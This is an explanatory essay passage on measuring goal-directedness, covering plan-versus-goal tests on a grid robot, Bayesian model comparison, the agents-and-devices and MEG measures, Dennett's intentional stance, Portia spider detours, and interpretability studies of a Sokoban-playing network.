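Boldness made almost no difference to whether the models reached the coin. With good statistics, though, the bold version needed about 42 per cent fewer calls than the cautious one and had one or two failed attempts per problem. Without good statistics, it saved few calls and failed far more often. On a second task, moving objects around a simulated house, the bold versions of the two models that did all 100 problems again made fewer calls and had more failures.

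Once a model had produced a plan, the researchers' software carried it out until it finished or the simulator rejected a move. The model had no chance to reconsider in between, so the failed attempts don't show that it was stubborn. In 20 per cent of the bold planning rounds, a move led to a different room from the one the plan named, and the software carried on. Nearly all of these rounds ended in a rejected move. The software then reported the error and asked for a new plan, so the study shows that the models can recover from a failed plan when prompted, but not that they would have dropped it unprompted.

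Another part of the study comes closer to showing a model keeping an assumption after finding it false. In it, the models wrote a formal description of the building, and a separate program worked out the route. When Gemini-3-Flash had the statistics, it sometimes put back a likely connection it had already found missing. Its failures from contradicting known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem, while those of the other two models fell slightly. The statistics were accurate for the set of problems as a whole, so Huang and colleagues did not measure how much harm misleading statistics would do.

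### Making the plan fail

To tell commitment from blind execution, a tester should make the plan fail obviously and with serious consequences, then see whether the agent drops the plan and still pursues the outcome. For example, a *committed robot* on the grid has the same map as the replanning robot, but it works out one route and doesn't look at the map again until a command fails to move it. The committed robot, the plan robot and the replanning robot each set off from A1, and someone blocks C2 after each robot's first move.

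| Robot | Commands | Finishes in |
|---|---|---|
| Plan robot | right, right, up, up | C1 |
| Committed robot | right, right, up, left, up, up, right | C3 |
| Replanning robot | right, up, up, right | C3 |

The plan robot and the committed robot send the same first three commands, and both bump into the block on the third. An observer who stopped watching then would class them together. They behave differently only after the failure is clear to the committed robot, and only if that robot still has time to respond.

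Keeping to a plan is also evidence of set behaviour only if it leaves the agent worse off than reconsidering would. An agent that ignores a slightly better route may be right to do so, just as the theatre-goer may be right to ignore the quartet. The tester can make keeping to the plan worse in steps, for example by raising the ticket price. Most people will pay £5 more than they expected, but most will turn away at £500 more, and at a lower price if changing their plans is easy. An agent that would pay any price it could, however simple the alternative, looks much more like one carrying out an instruction.

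What the agent does after dropping its plan matters as much as dropping it, because many programs stop when they meet an error and then pursue nothing else. If the theatre-goer comes back the following night, they probably wanted to see that play. If they go to hear the quartet, they may just have wanted an evening out. If they go home, the tester has learned little about what they wanted.

The tester therefore has to leave another way to reach the outcome and, as in the earlier tests, make sure the agent can discover it. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) define an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which it may drop the goal. One natural condition is that the agent believes the goal is out of reach, so an agent that gave up because C3 itself was blocked would still count as committed. The tester also can't rely on an announced plan to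 learn what the agent is committed to, since agents sometimes depart from the plans they declare.

A resolute agent could still fail this test. Someone who drinks the toxin does so knowing that it will make them ill and that they have nothing left to gain, and a machine with Bratman's built-in rule might stick to its plan in the same way. The tester can distinguish such agents from those with set behaviour by changing the situation before the agent commits to a plan. A resolute chooser won't plan to drink the toxin if nobody offers the million, whereas the plan robot will set off to the right even if told beforehand that B1 is blocked.

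## Weighing a goal explanation against a plan explanation

Most of the tests so far depend on a run that separates the two explanations, such as one in which someone blocks the usual route, but accidents can make real records harder to interpret. A robot with a goal may make a wrong move, and a robot with a fixed plan may slip and happen to finish in the right place. An observer can allow for such accidents by modelling both the goal and the plan and comparing how well each model predicts the same record.

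### The intentional stance

The idea of judging goals by prediction comes mostly from Daniel Dennett. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and similar states to them. Someone who takes this *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it should do given what it believes and wants, and predicts that it will do that. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts the system's behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics.

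According to Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), assuming that a chess opponent wants to win usually rules out about 90 per cent of the legal moves.

The intentional stance works on too many things, however. We can predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that Dennett therefore counted something as having beliefs and desires only if an observer *needs* the stance to make many reliable predictions about its behaviour. The lectern doesn't qualify, because physics predicts its behaviour just as well.

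In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett sets a similar requirement, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, triggered by different things it senses, and its physiology is unlikely to reveal anything common to these behaviours alone. Describing them all as food-seeking groups them and allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible. In a thermostat, a single mechanism already unifies the behaviour.

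On either view, a goal explanation has to account for the behaviour better than a rival explanation. An observer who writes both down as models can calculate how much better one is than the other.

### Two runs on the grid

Suppose a robot starts from A1 on the open grid and sends right, right, up, up. Someone then returns it to A1 and blocks B1, and it sends up, right, right, up. The observer has two models:

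- The *plan model* intends right, right, up, up on every run.
- The *goal model* picks one of the shortest open routes to C3, each with equal probability, and intends to follow it.

In both models, the robot sends the command it intends with probability 0.95 and each of the other three with probability 0.05 ÷ 3, or about 0.0167. A model's *likelihood* is the probability it assigns to what the robot actually did.

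| Run | Plan model | Goal model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 0.95⁴ = 0.815 | 1/6 × 0.95⁴ = 0.136 | 6 to 1 for the plan |
| B1 blocked | 0.95² × 0.0167² = 0.00025 | 1/3 × 0.95⁴ = 0.272 | About 1,080 to 1 for the goal |

Under the goal model, the agent has six routes to choose from on the open grid and three when B1 is blocked. The table leaves out the tiny chance that two errors turn one route into another. Under the plan model, the second run contains two errors, in the first and third commands.

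Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of about 180 to 1 in favour of the goal. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies this by the odds they started with. Someone who had thought a plan ten times as likely as a goal should now think a goal about 18 times as likely as a plan.

The first run counts against the goal explanation, even though the robot reached C3, because the plan model made the more specific prediction and was right. How strongly the second run supports the goal explanation depends on the assumed error rate. Together, the two runs favour the goal explanation by about 4,900 to 1 if the error rate is 1 per cent, but by only about 8 to 1 if it is 20 per cent, because a robot that makes more errors could more easily have taken the detour by accident.

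### A preferred route

The goal model above assumes that the robot is equally likely to take any of the shortest routes. If it took the same route on three more open-grid runs, each would favour the plan by 6 to 1, and the total evidence would slightly favour the plan. But a robot can pursue a goal and still prefer one route. The replanning robot breaks ties by going right first, and a goal model with this preference predicts both runs as confidently as possible. It does as well as the plan model on the first run, so further runs on the open grid would not favour either model. The second run favours it by about 3,250 to 1.

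The observer can't fairly add the preference after seeing the first run. If they had guessed beforehand that the robot goes up first, the goal model would have predicted up, up, right, right, and the first run would have counted against it by more than 10 million to 1. It is fairer to give each preference a probability of one half beforehand. The first run then almost rules out the upward preference, and the two runs together favour the goal model by about 1,600 to 1.

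None of this shows that the robot has a goal, because the observer has left out the rule robot, which follows "go right if you can, otherwise up." That rule also predicts both runs perfectly, as well as the goal model that goes right first and 18 times better than the one that picks routes at random. Blocking C2 distinguishes the rule from the goal models, because the replanning robot then sends right, up, up, right, and the second command would be an error under the rule. This favours the goal model that goes right first over the rule by 57 to 1. It favours the random model by only 19 to 1, which barely outweighs the earlier 18 to 1 in favour of the rule.

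### Agents and devices

To avoid leaving out a good rival, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two large families of models. A *device* is a rule that turns what the system has observed and done so far directly into probabilities for its next action. An *agent* is a model that first specifies what the system is trying to maximise, and then derives the actions from that. Each family's likelihood is a weighted average over its members:

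*L*(device) = Σ *w*(*d*) × *P*(actions | observations, device *d*)

*L*(agent) = Σ *w*(*u*) × *P*(actions | observations, utility function *u*).

The weights in each family add up to 1. If the observer starts with no preference between the families, the probability that the system is an agent is

*P*(agent | record) = *L*(agent) ÷ (*L*(agent) + *L*(device)).

Three of Dennett's examples show what the comparison should capture. Saying that a thrown stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics explains its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. The goal of winning describes the network more simply than the enormous list of apparently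 arbitrary numbers that makes it up. The comparison therefore treats a policy that someone worked out in advance, such as the list of 2,304 entries, the same as a planner that behaves in the same way.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. A device could respond to the kind of cell in front of it (six kinds) and to its own last move (four kinds). With four possible moves for each of the 24 combinations, there are about 280 trillion error-free devices. The device family also allows for errors, and its predictions change as the record grows. If a combination has come up *n* times and the triangle made a particular move *k* of those times, the family gives that move a probability of (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 4) the next time the combination comes up.

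The agent family had four possible goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, a program worked out the best moves from every cell. The agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the method averages over all values of ε. If *b* of the triangle's *T* moves were best moves, this average is

1 ÷ ((*T* + 1) × *C*(*T*, *b*)),

where *C*(*T*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* moves out of *T*. The method then divides by the number of equally good, or equally bad, moves at each step. Twenty perfect moves with only one best move each time would have a probability of 1/21 under the right goal, but less than one in a trillion by guesswork.

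The table gives minus the natural logarithm of each family's likelihood, so lower is better.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
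| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight run to the magenta balloon favours the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. Even the clumsy trip to the blue balloon is strong evidence of goal-directedness, because something that simply reacted to nearby cells would be unlikely to get there.

The results also depend heavily on what the observer includes in each family. The triangle that switched balloons scored 30.3 as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change during a run. With a single goal throughout, it scored 92.1 and looked like a device. The triangle that followed walls might have been an agent that wanted to stay near them, but the four goals did not include this.

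The method gave a 92 per cent probability that the random triangle was a device. But an observer who gave every move a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either family. The method had to choose between two bad explanations, so an observer should also check that the chosen one predicts the moves better than guessing.

Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version that includes every computable device and gives each one a weight of 2^(−*l*), where *l* is the length in bits of its shortest description. But one of these devices is a general program that reads a goal and works out what to do, so describing any agent as a device adds only the fixed length of that program. To keep the two apart, the observer has to penalise devices for computing time as well as length. If agents' planning time is not penalised too, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau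 and colleagues suggest counting the length of an agent's utility function twice, which is a reasonable fix but shows that the observer is choosing the penalties.

### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy's measure also uses description length, but asks how hard it would be to match a policy's performance without copying it. *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* calls it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure and defines a policy's score as

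*g*(π) = max [ min *K*(π′) − *K*(*U*, *M*) ].

*K* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The minimum is over every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by the utility function *U*, given the starting beliefs that *M* specifies. The maximum (strictly, the least upper bound) is over all choices of *U* and *M*. A policy scores highly if it is good at something that is easy to state but hard to do well. If the shortest policy that does at least as well takes 5,000 bits, and the goal and beliefs together take 500, the score is at least 4,500.

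This answers Shah's objection that every policy maximises some utility function. The utility function built from the plan robot's list of commands is about as long as the plan, so subtracting its length leaves a score of roughly zero. No other utility function can give the plan robot a high score either. A policy always does at least as well as itself, so its score can't be much higher than its own length, and a list of four commands takes 8 bits plus a little for the program that reads it.

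Unfortunately, the replanning robot scores badly too, because a route-finder is also a short program. A commenter made the general objection that explicit optimisation algorithms are simple to describe. A program that plays perfect chess needs little more than the rules and an instruction to search every continuation. It would take impractically long to choose a move, but running time doesn't affect *K*.

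Kosoy agreed and expects this version to be only a toy model. A more realistic one would penalize computation as well as length, and Kosoy had already defined a measure that does so. Jonsson and Backstrom's result on universal plans suggests why this could help. If no policy that copes with a large world can be both small and fast, then every policy that matches a good planner would incur a large penalty, while the goal would still have a short description.

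### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to calculate, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing.

The observer can't assume that the system always makes the best choice, since that would exclude clumsy agents. So for each level of success that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and how good it is at pursuing it. For a single decision, these policies have the form

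*P*β(*a* | *s*) = exp(β × *U*(*s*, *a*)) ÷ Σ exp(β × *U*(*s*, *a*′)),

where *U*(*s*, *a*) is the expected utility of action *a* in situation *s* and the sum is over all available actions. When β is 0, the system acts at random, and as β grows it makes the best choice more and more reliably. MEG uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ ln *P*β(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ].

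The sum is over the system's decisions, and *n* is the number of actions available at each one.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right, each with probability one half, and heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese −1, so setting β = ln 2 makes the formula predict exactly 80 per cent. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

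MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score, and that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't influence. A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues could make the score negative in such cases, but they kept the simpler version.

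MEG compares a goal with chance rather than with a plan, so it can give the plan robot and the replanning robot the same score. Suppose the utility is 1 for finishing in C3 after four moves and 0 otherwise. Of the 256 possible sequences of four commands, six reach C3 on the open grid, and both robots score ln(256 ÷ 6) = 3.75 out of a possible 5.55. If someone blocks B1 on half of the runs, the replanning robot's score rises to 4.10 and the plan robot's drops to 1.35. Like the other tests, MEG separates the two only if the record includes runs in which the plan fails.

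MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on CliffWorld, a small grid in which an agent has to cross to the far corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. As the share of random moves rose from 10 to 50 per cent, the score for the designers' reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2. With a neural network searching for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score fell from 26.1 to 2.9.

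An observer who doesn't know the goal can search in this way over every utility function of some chosen variables. Those variables must exclude the system's own actions, because otherwise any policy without randomness will get the top score, for the same reason that the plan robot maximised the utility function built from its list. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system's goal depends on, the score will be misleadingly low.

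The score also depends on the situations the system usually meets. Two nearly identical policies can score very differently if one early choice sends them to different parts of the environment. Kenton and colleagues' definition avoids this because it depends on how a system would adapt to changes, which is also their response to measures based on compression. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by calculating MEG after such changes, but leave this for later work.

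### Which goal?

Even an observer who has ruled out a plan may be unable to tell which goal a system has. The robot's goal in the two runs might be to reach C3, or to reach C3 in four moves. Placing blocks before the robot leaves A1 can't distinguish these goals, because whenever C3 is reachable, some route takes four moves. To tell them apart, the observer has to block C2 once the robot is in C1. If the goal is just to reach C3, the robot will go back and arrive after six moves. If the goal is to arrive in four, it has no reason to continue.

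A more specific goal often predicts an agent's behaviour better, even when the designer intended a broader one. In a second CliffWorld experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the rewarded area from one square to four. The optimal agent's score for the designers' reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger target is easier to reach. The score for the best utility function the neural network could find stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did. An observer who concluded that the agent didn't want the other squares would mispredict its behaviour if it were placed next to one of them.

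A similar problem arises when an agent pursues one thing as a means to another. Suppose again that C3 matters to the robot only because of its charging point. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect an end only through some means, its score for the means is at least as high as its score for the end. The robot will therefore score at least as high for reaching C3 as for charging. This helps an observer detect goals, because an agent with a goal for next week must already show signs of it in what it does about tomorrow. But to tell whether the robot's end is C3 or charging, the observer has to move the charging point.

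The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of plankton that move in response to light but benefit from something other than the light. As long as the light and the benefit go together, either one predicts where the plankton will be. If an experimenter used a lamp to separate them, the light would predict the movements better. The light is therefore the better guide to where the plankton will go next, but a biologist who asks what the movements are for would point to the benefit.

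Some differences between goals never show in behaviour. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two utility functions, given the same beliefs, the two functions must agree up to scale in the neighbourhood of any history. A reader's question led Kosoy to see that this is false as stated, because a utility function can be altered to give 0 after an action that the agent never takes. For example, the replanning robot never bumps into an edge when a route is open, so it would act the same way if C3 became worthless to it after such a bump.

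Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't reveal a system's utility function. *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* argues that it can for highly agentic policies, but accepts that there is no natural way to attribute a utility function to a rock. Kosoy thinks the false conjecture can be repaired, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Either way, an observer who can't tell whether a bump would spoil C3 for the robot can still predict where the robot will go.

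### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score measures how well a particular modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with awkward cases for MEG. If a mouse is on a grid with no cheese, every strategy is equally good at finding cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching as well as possible. MEG gives zero here, but they argue that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think whether this mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how someone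 sets up the model.

These cases are not a serious problem for MEG. If every policy leads to the same utility, the most random policy that achieves it chooses uniformly at random, so MEG is zero whether or not the modeller draws an arrow from the mouse's choice to the outcome. A score of zero means that the record contains no evidence of the goal, though the mouse may still be hungry. This is the right result, because the mouse has no way to show what it wants.

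Rajcic and Søgaard's argument from granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. More generally, they ask how an observer could distinguish a goal with certain conditions from a goal with those conditions and one more. They doubt that anyone can define goals precisely enough to do this outside toy examples.

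They also describe two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, which the single-agent models behind MEG can't represent. Models from game theory can represent this, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, but the difficulty of the calculation doesn't make the answer subjective, just as it doesn't make the best move in chess a matter of opinion.

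A *projectivist* goes further and holds that goals are something observers read into behaviour, as people see faces in clouds. People certainly do this. In the 1960s, users became attached to ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning statements into questions. But comparing models can expose the mistake. Someone who assumes that ELIZA wants to help will predict its next reply less accurately than someone who knows the keyword rules.

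Dennett answers the projectivist with a picture of 900 dots that form five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are out of place, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. With enough stray dots, the list of exceptions grows so long that this description is no shorter. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can find it. Creatures with other senses or interests might therefore notice real patterns that we miss.

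Both kinds of robot leave real patterns in this sense. "Always C3" describes where the replanning robot finishes in all 56 combinations of a starting cell and a block, and "always right, right, up, up" describes what the plan robot sends. Neither description fits the other robot, even if an observer would like to see a goal in the plan robot.

A harder objection involves an imaginary Martian scientist who can predict people from physics alone. The Martian doesn't need the intentional stance, so if an agent has goals only when an observer needs that stance to predict it, people have no goals from the Martian's point of view. Dennett replies that the Martian would miss a real pattern. It could calculate each of the replanning robot's 56 runs atom by atom without noticing that they all end in the same cell for the same reason.

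*Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises Dennett's position as a compromise in which there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance models it for a given observer. Taking this position means conceding much of what Rajcic and Søgaard claim, and they don't object to using the measures as practical tools, provided that people state their assumptions. Anyone who uses the same two models and the same error rate will get 180 to 1 from the two runs on the grid. Someone who adds the rule robot will get a different answer, but can then block C2 to find out which answer was right.

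The same approach works for deciding how specifically to describe a goal, when the difference matters to someone. If two observers disagree about whether the mouse wants cheese or anything fatty, they can offer it butter and see whether it goes for that too.

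## Looking for the goal inside the system

Two robots can behave alike in every test an observer has tried and still work differently. The replanning robot contains a route-finder and a marked map, while the other robot contains only a list of 2,304 entries. An observer who looks inside both can predict, without a trial, that only the replanning robot will go to A3 if the charging point is moved there.

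### Okasha's inner representation

A tadpole turns into a frog, a salamander regrows a lost limb and a salmon finds the stream where it hatched. Each process reliably reaches an end point despite disturbances, but Okasha points out that we learn nothing about the others from knowing how one works. They may share only the way people react to them, since psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Okasha thinks goal-directed processes form a single natural kind only if each arises partly from an inner state that represents its end point.

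A system can represent a goal without being conscious of it, by storing a goal state, comparing it with its actual state and acting to make the two match. This account can explain the salmon whose stream has dried up, because the representation can exist without the stream. It also keeps the attractive part of Mayr's program account, the idea that something already present steers the behaviour. The tadpole is harder to explain because its genes would have to represent the adult frog, which Okasha accepts is controversial. He concludes that if the processes people call goal-directed don't all involve representing a goal, they are not one kind of thing.

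Nagel replied to Mayr that people recognise goals without seeing inside anything. A behaviourist can repeat this, and Okasha can repeat that recognising a goal is a separate matter. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if someone can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. It notes that a maze-solver could use either good rules of thumb or a systematic search. A commenter on the essay gives a more careful version of the behaviourist's reply, objecting that these two solvers wouldn't behave alike in every maze, and that if they did, the difference inside them would be irrelevant.

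That seems right for prediction. But nobody can test every maze, and someone who knows the rules of thumb can work out in which untested mazes those rules would fail.

### The Portia spider's detours

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. In *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata*, Tarsitano and Andrew (1999) gave spiders two routes to a lure. When one route had a gap, the spiders looked over both and took the complete one. Okasha attributes such apparently planned detours to the rule of thumb about horizontal lines in the spider's view, which sets its direction at each moment. A fixed rule can therefore produce flexible routes, as in Nilsson's three-line program.

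Later experiments suggest that this rule isn't the whole explanation. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, describe one in which a *Portia* spider stood on a tower and saw two walkways, one leading to lures made from dead spiders and the other to pieces of leaf. Water, which *Portia* avoids, surrounded the apparatus. To reach the walkway that led to the lures, the spider had to climb down and walk away from them, and the experimenters removed both displays once it had left the tower. None of the spiders had seen the apparatus before, yet 251 chose the walkway that had led to the lures and only 15 chose the other.

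A rule that responds only to what is in view can't explain this, because the prey was no longer visible. But a rule could still guide the spider's eyes while it is on the tower, and afterwards the spider would only need to remember where the chosen walkway began. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes the spiders as holding an action plan in memory, which would not yet be a goal.

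Separate evidence suggests that the spider keeps track of the prey. In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson sometimes added a causeway that led straight to the display. Among spiders that didn't take an exit, 49 of 60 took the causeway when it was there, and 38 of 60 took the winding walkway when it wasn't. When the display held leaf pieces instead of prey, none of 49 spiders took the walkway.

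In another experiment that Cross and colleagues describe, a spider prepared to attack a lure, which a shutter then hid for 90 seconds. Fewer spiders attacked if the experimenters had replaced the lure with one of a different species or colour, but turning it to face another way had no detectable effect. The spider apparently remembers what it was hunting and compares this with what it sees, much as Okasha's account requires. It may choose its route by a fixed rule and still have a representation of what is at the end of the route.

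### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can alter their internal states and watch what happens. Several groups have done this with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box in a walled grid onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, a network that learned to play games such as Sokoban from reward alone, without a built-in planner or model of the game. It solved more Sokoban levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move, which suggested that it was planning. But it might have been using complicated rules of thumb that also worked better with more time.

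In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a DRC network. They trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. These probes did much better than ones that received only the picture of the board, so the network had computed a good deal about its future moves.

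Bush and colleagues then watched the predictions change as the network computed. Chains of predicted moves grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network began with an appealing route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate.

A probe may find information that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network used what the probe found, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels with a short and a long route. In 200 of them the routes were for walking to the boxes, and in the other 200 they were for pushing a box to a target. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start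 of the long route. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

| Layer of the network altered | Long walk: probe's pattern | Long walk: random pattern | Long push: probe's pattern | Long push: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
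| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The changes to walking routes worked nearly every time. The result for pushing in layer 1 is weaker because random patterns produced the long route in almost a third of cases.

The researchers had designed these simple levels for the test. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a similar test on difficult standard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Altering the predicted direction of a box changed its actual direction to match in 49.3 per cent of cases. Changes that would have left a box stuck against a wall often failed. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. Altering the predicted direction of the player worked in only 7.1 per cent of cases, or 20.7 per cent by the second measure.

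The network's behaviour after the interference is better evidence about goals. In most cases, once the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it made a better one and followed it. This is James's test with the obstacle inside the system. Since the network still found a way to solve the level after its plan was disturbed, something other than that plan must have been guiding it.

Inspecting the network also explained behaviour that an observer scoring only the moves would have counted as a mistake. The player sometimes walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. Giving the network six steps' worth of computing time at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

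### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read much of the plan without probes. The network's activity is divided into channels, each a grid that matches the board. High activity at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means the network will push a box right from that square.

The network builds its plan by the following steps:

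1. It marks likely moves next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. Learned connections extend these marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it, so that another path can take over.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Clearing the memory of the 59 channels that held the plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, whereas clearing 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Altering the box channels changed the next move as intended in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for probes.

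Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They think activity in the channels resembles an estimate of how good each move is. The earlier Sokoban study looked for such estimates but found none, and it suggested, with low confidence, that the network didn't compare several plans before choosing one. The 2025 evidence for competing paths is good, but calling a path's strength a value is more a matter of interpretation, because it doesn't track the reward the network received in training.

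The network's activity doesn't record how long a path is, even though training penalised every step and the network usually takes short routes. It usually chooses a short path because the path's two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. An observer would naturally infer from the training and the short routes that the network's goal is to solve the level quickly, but the mechanism supports the simpler goal of solving the level, with speed as a by-product of how the network plans.

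### The world-model theorem

The network's learned connections also contain part of a model of the game, since they represent where a box will be after each push. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some agents must contain such a model, whatever their design.

The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal as an instruction. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which its probability of success can fall below that of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this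 agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.72.

The proof also assumes that

- the world has finitely many states and at least two actions,
- the agent can see the whole state and doesn't choose its actions at random,
- the effects of actions don't change over time, and
- the agent can get from any state to any other.

Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. If the agent meets the standard for all goals up to depth *n*, where *n* is greater than 1, someone who knows only its policy can calculate an estimate *P̂* such that

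|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If *P* is 0.75, an agent with a failure rate (δ) of 0.1 that can handle goals of depth (*n*) 101 gives an estimate within about 0.065 of the true value. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives an estimate within about 0.02 if it can handle goals of depth 10,001.

The method is to offer the agent a choice of goals and see which it picks. Suppose a robot's command to go right from A1 works 75 per cent of the time. The robot will try it ten times, returning to A1 in between, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, either at most *k* successes or more than *k*. For *k* = 7, the probabilities are about 47 and 53 per cent, so a perfect agent picks "more than 7". For *k* = 8, it picks "at most 8", which has a probability of about 76 per cent. The switch between 7 and 8 suggests a success rate of about 7.5 in 10. Richens and Everitt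 had used switching points in a similar way, but they studied agents that adapt to changes in their surroundings rather than to new goals.

The result depends on the agent having goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next step even if nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its policy. The failure rate matters less in practice than the theorem suggests. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that did well on average.

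Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the world or act partly at random. An agent that acts partly at random must still have a model if its failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem applies even to agents that can handle only goals with two alternatives.

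The theorem doesn't cover the Sokoban network, which has only one task and can't undo some of its pushes. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. A long enough list of moves would also encode a model, and Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes one.

The method of Richens and colleagues also doesn't find the agent's goal. It recovers the agent's model from its policy and goals that are already known. Planning produces a policy from a model and a goal. An observer looking for an unknown goal has to infer it from the policy and the model.

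### Altering the goal instead of the plan

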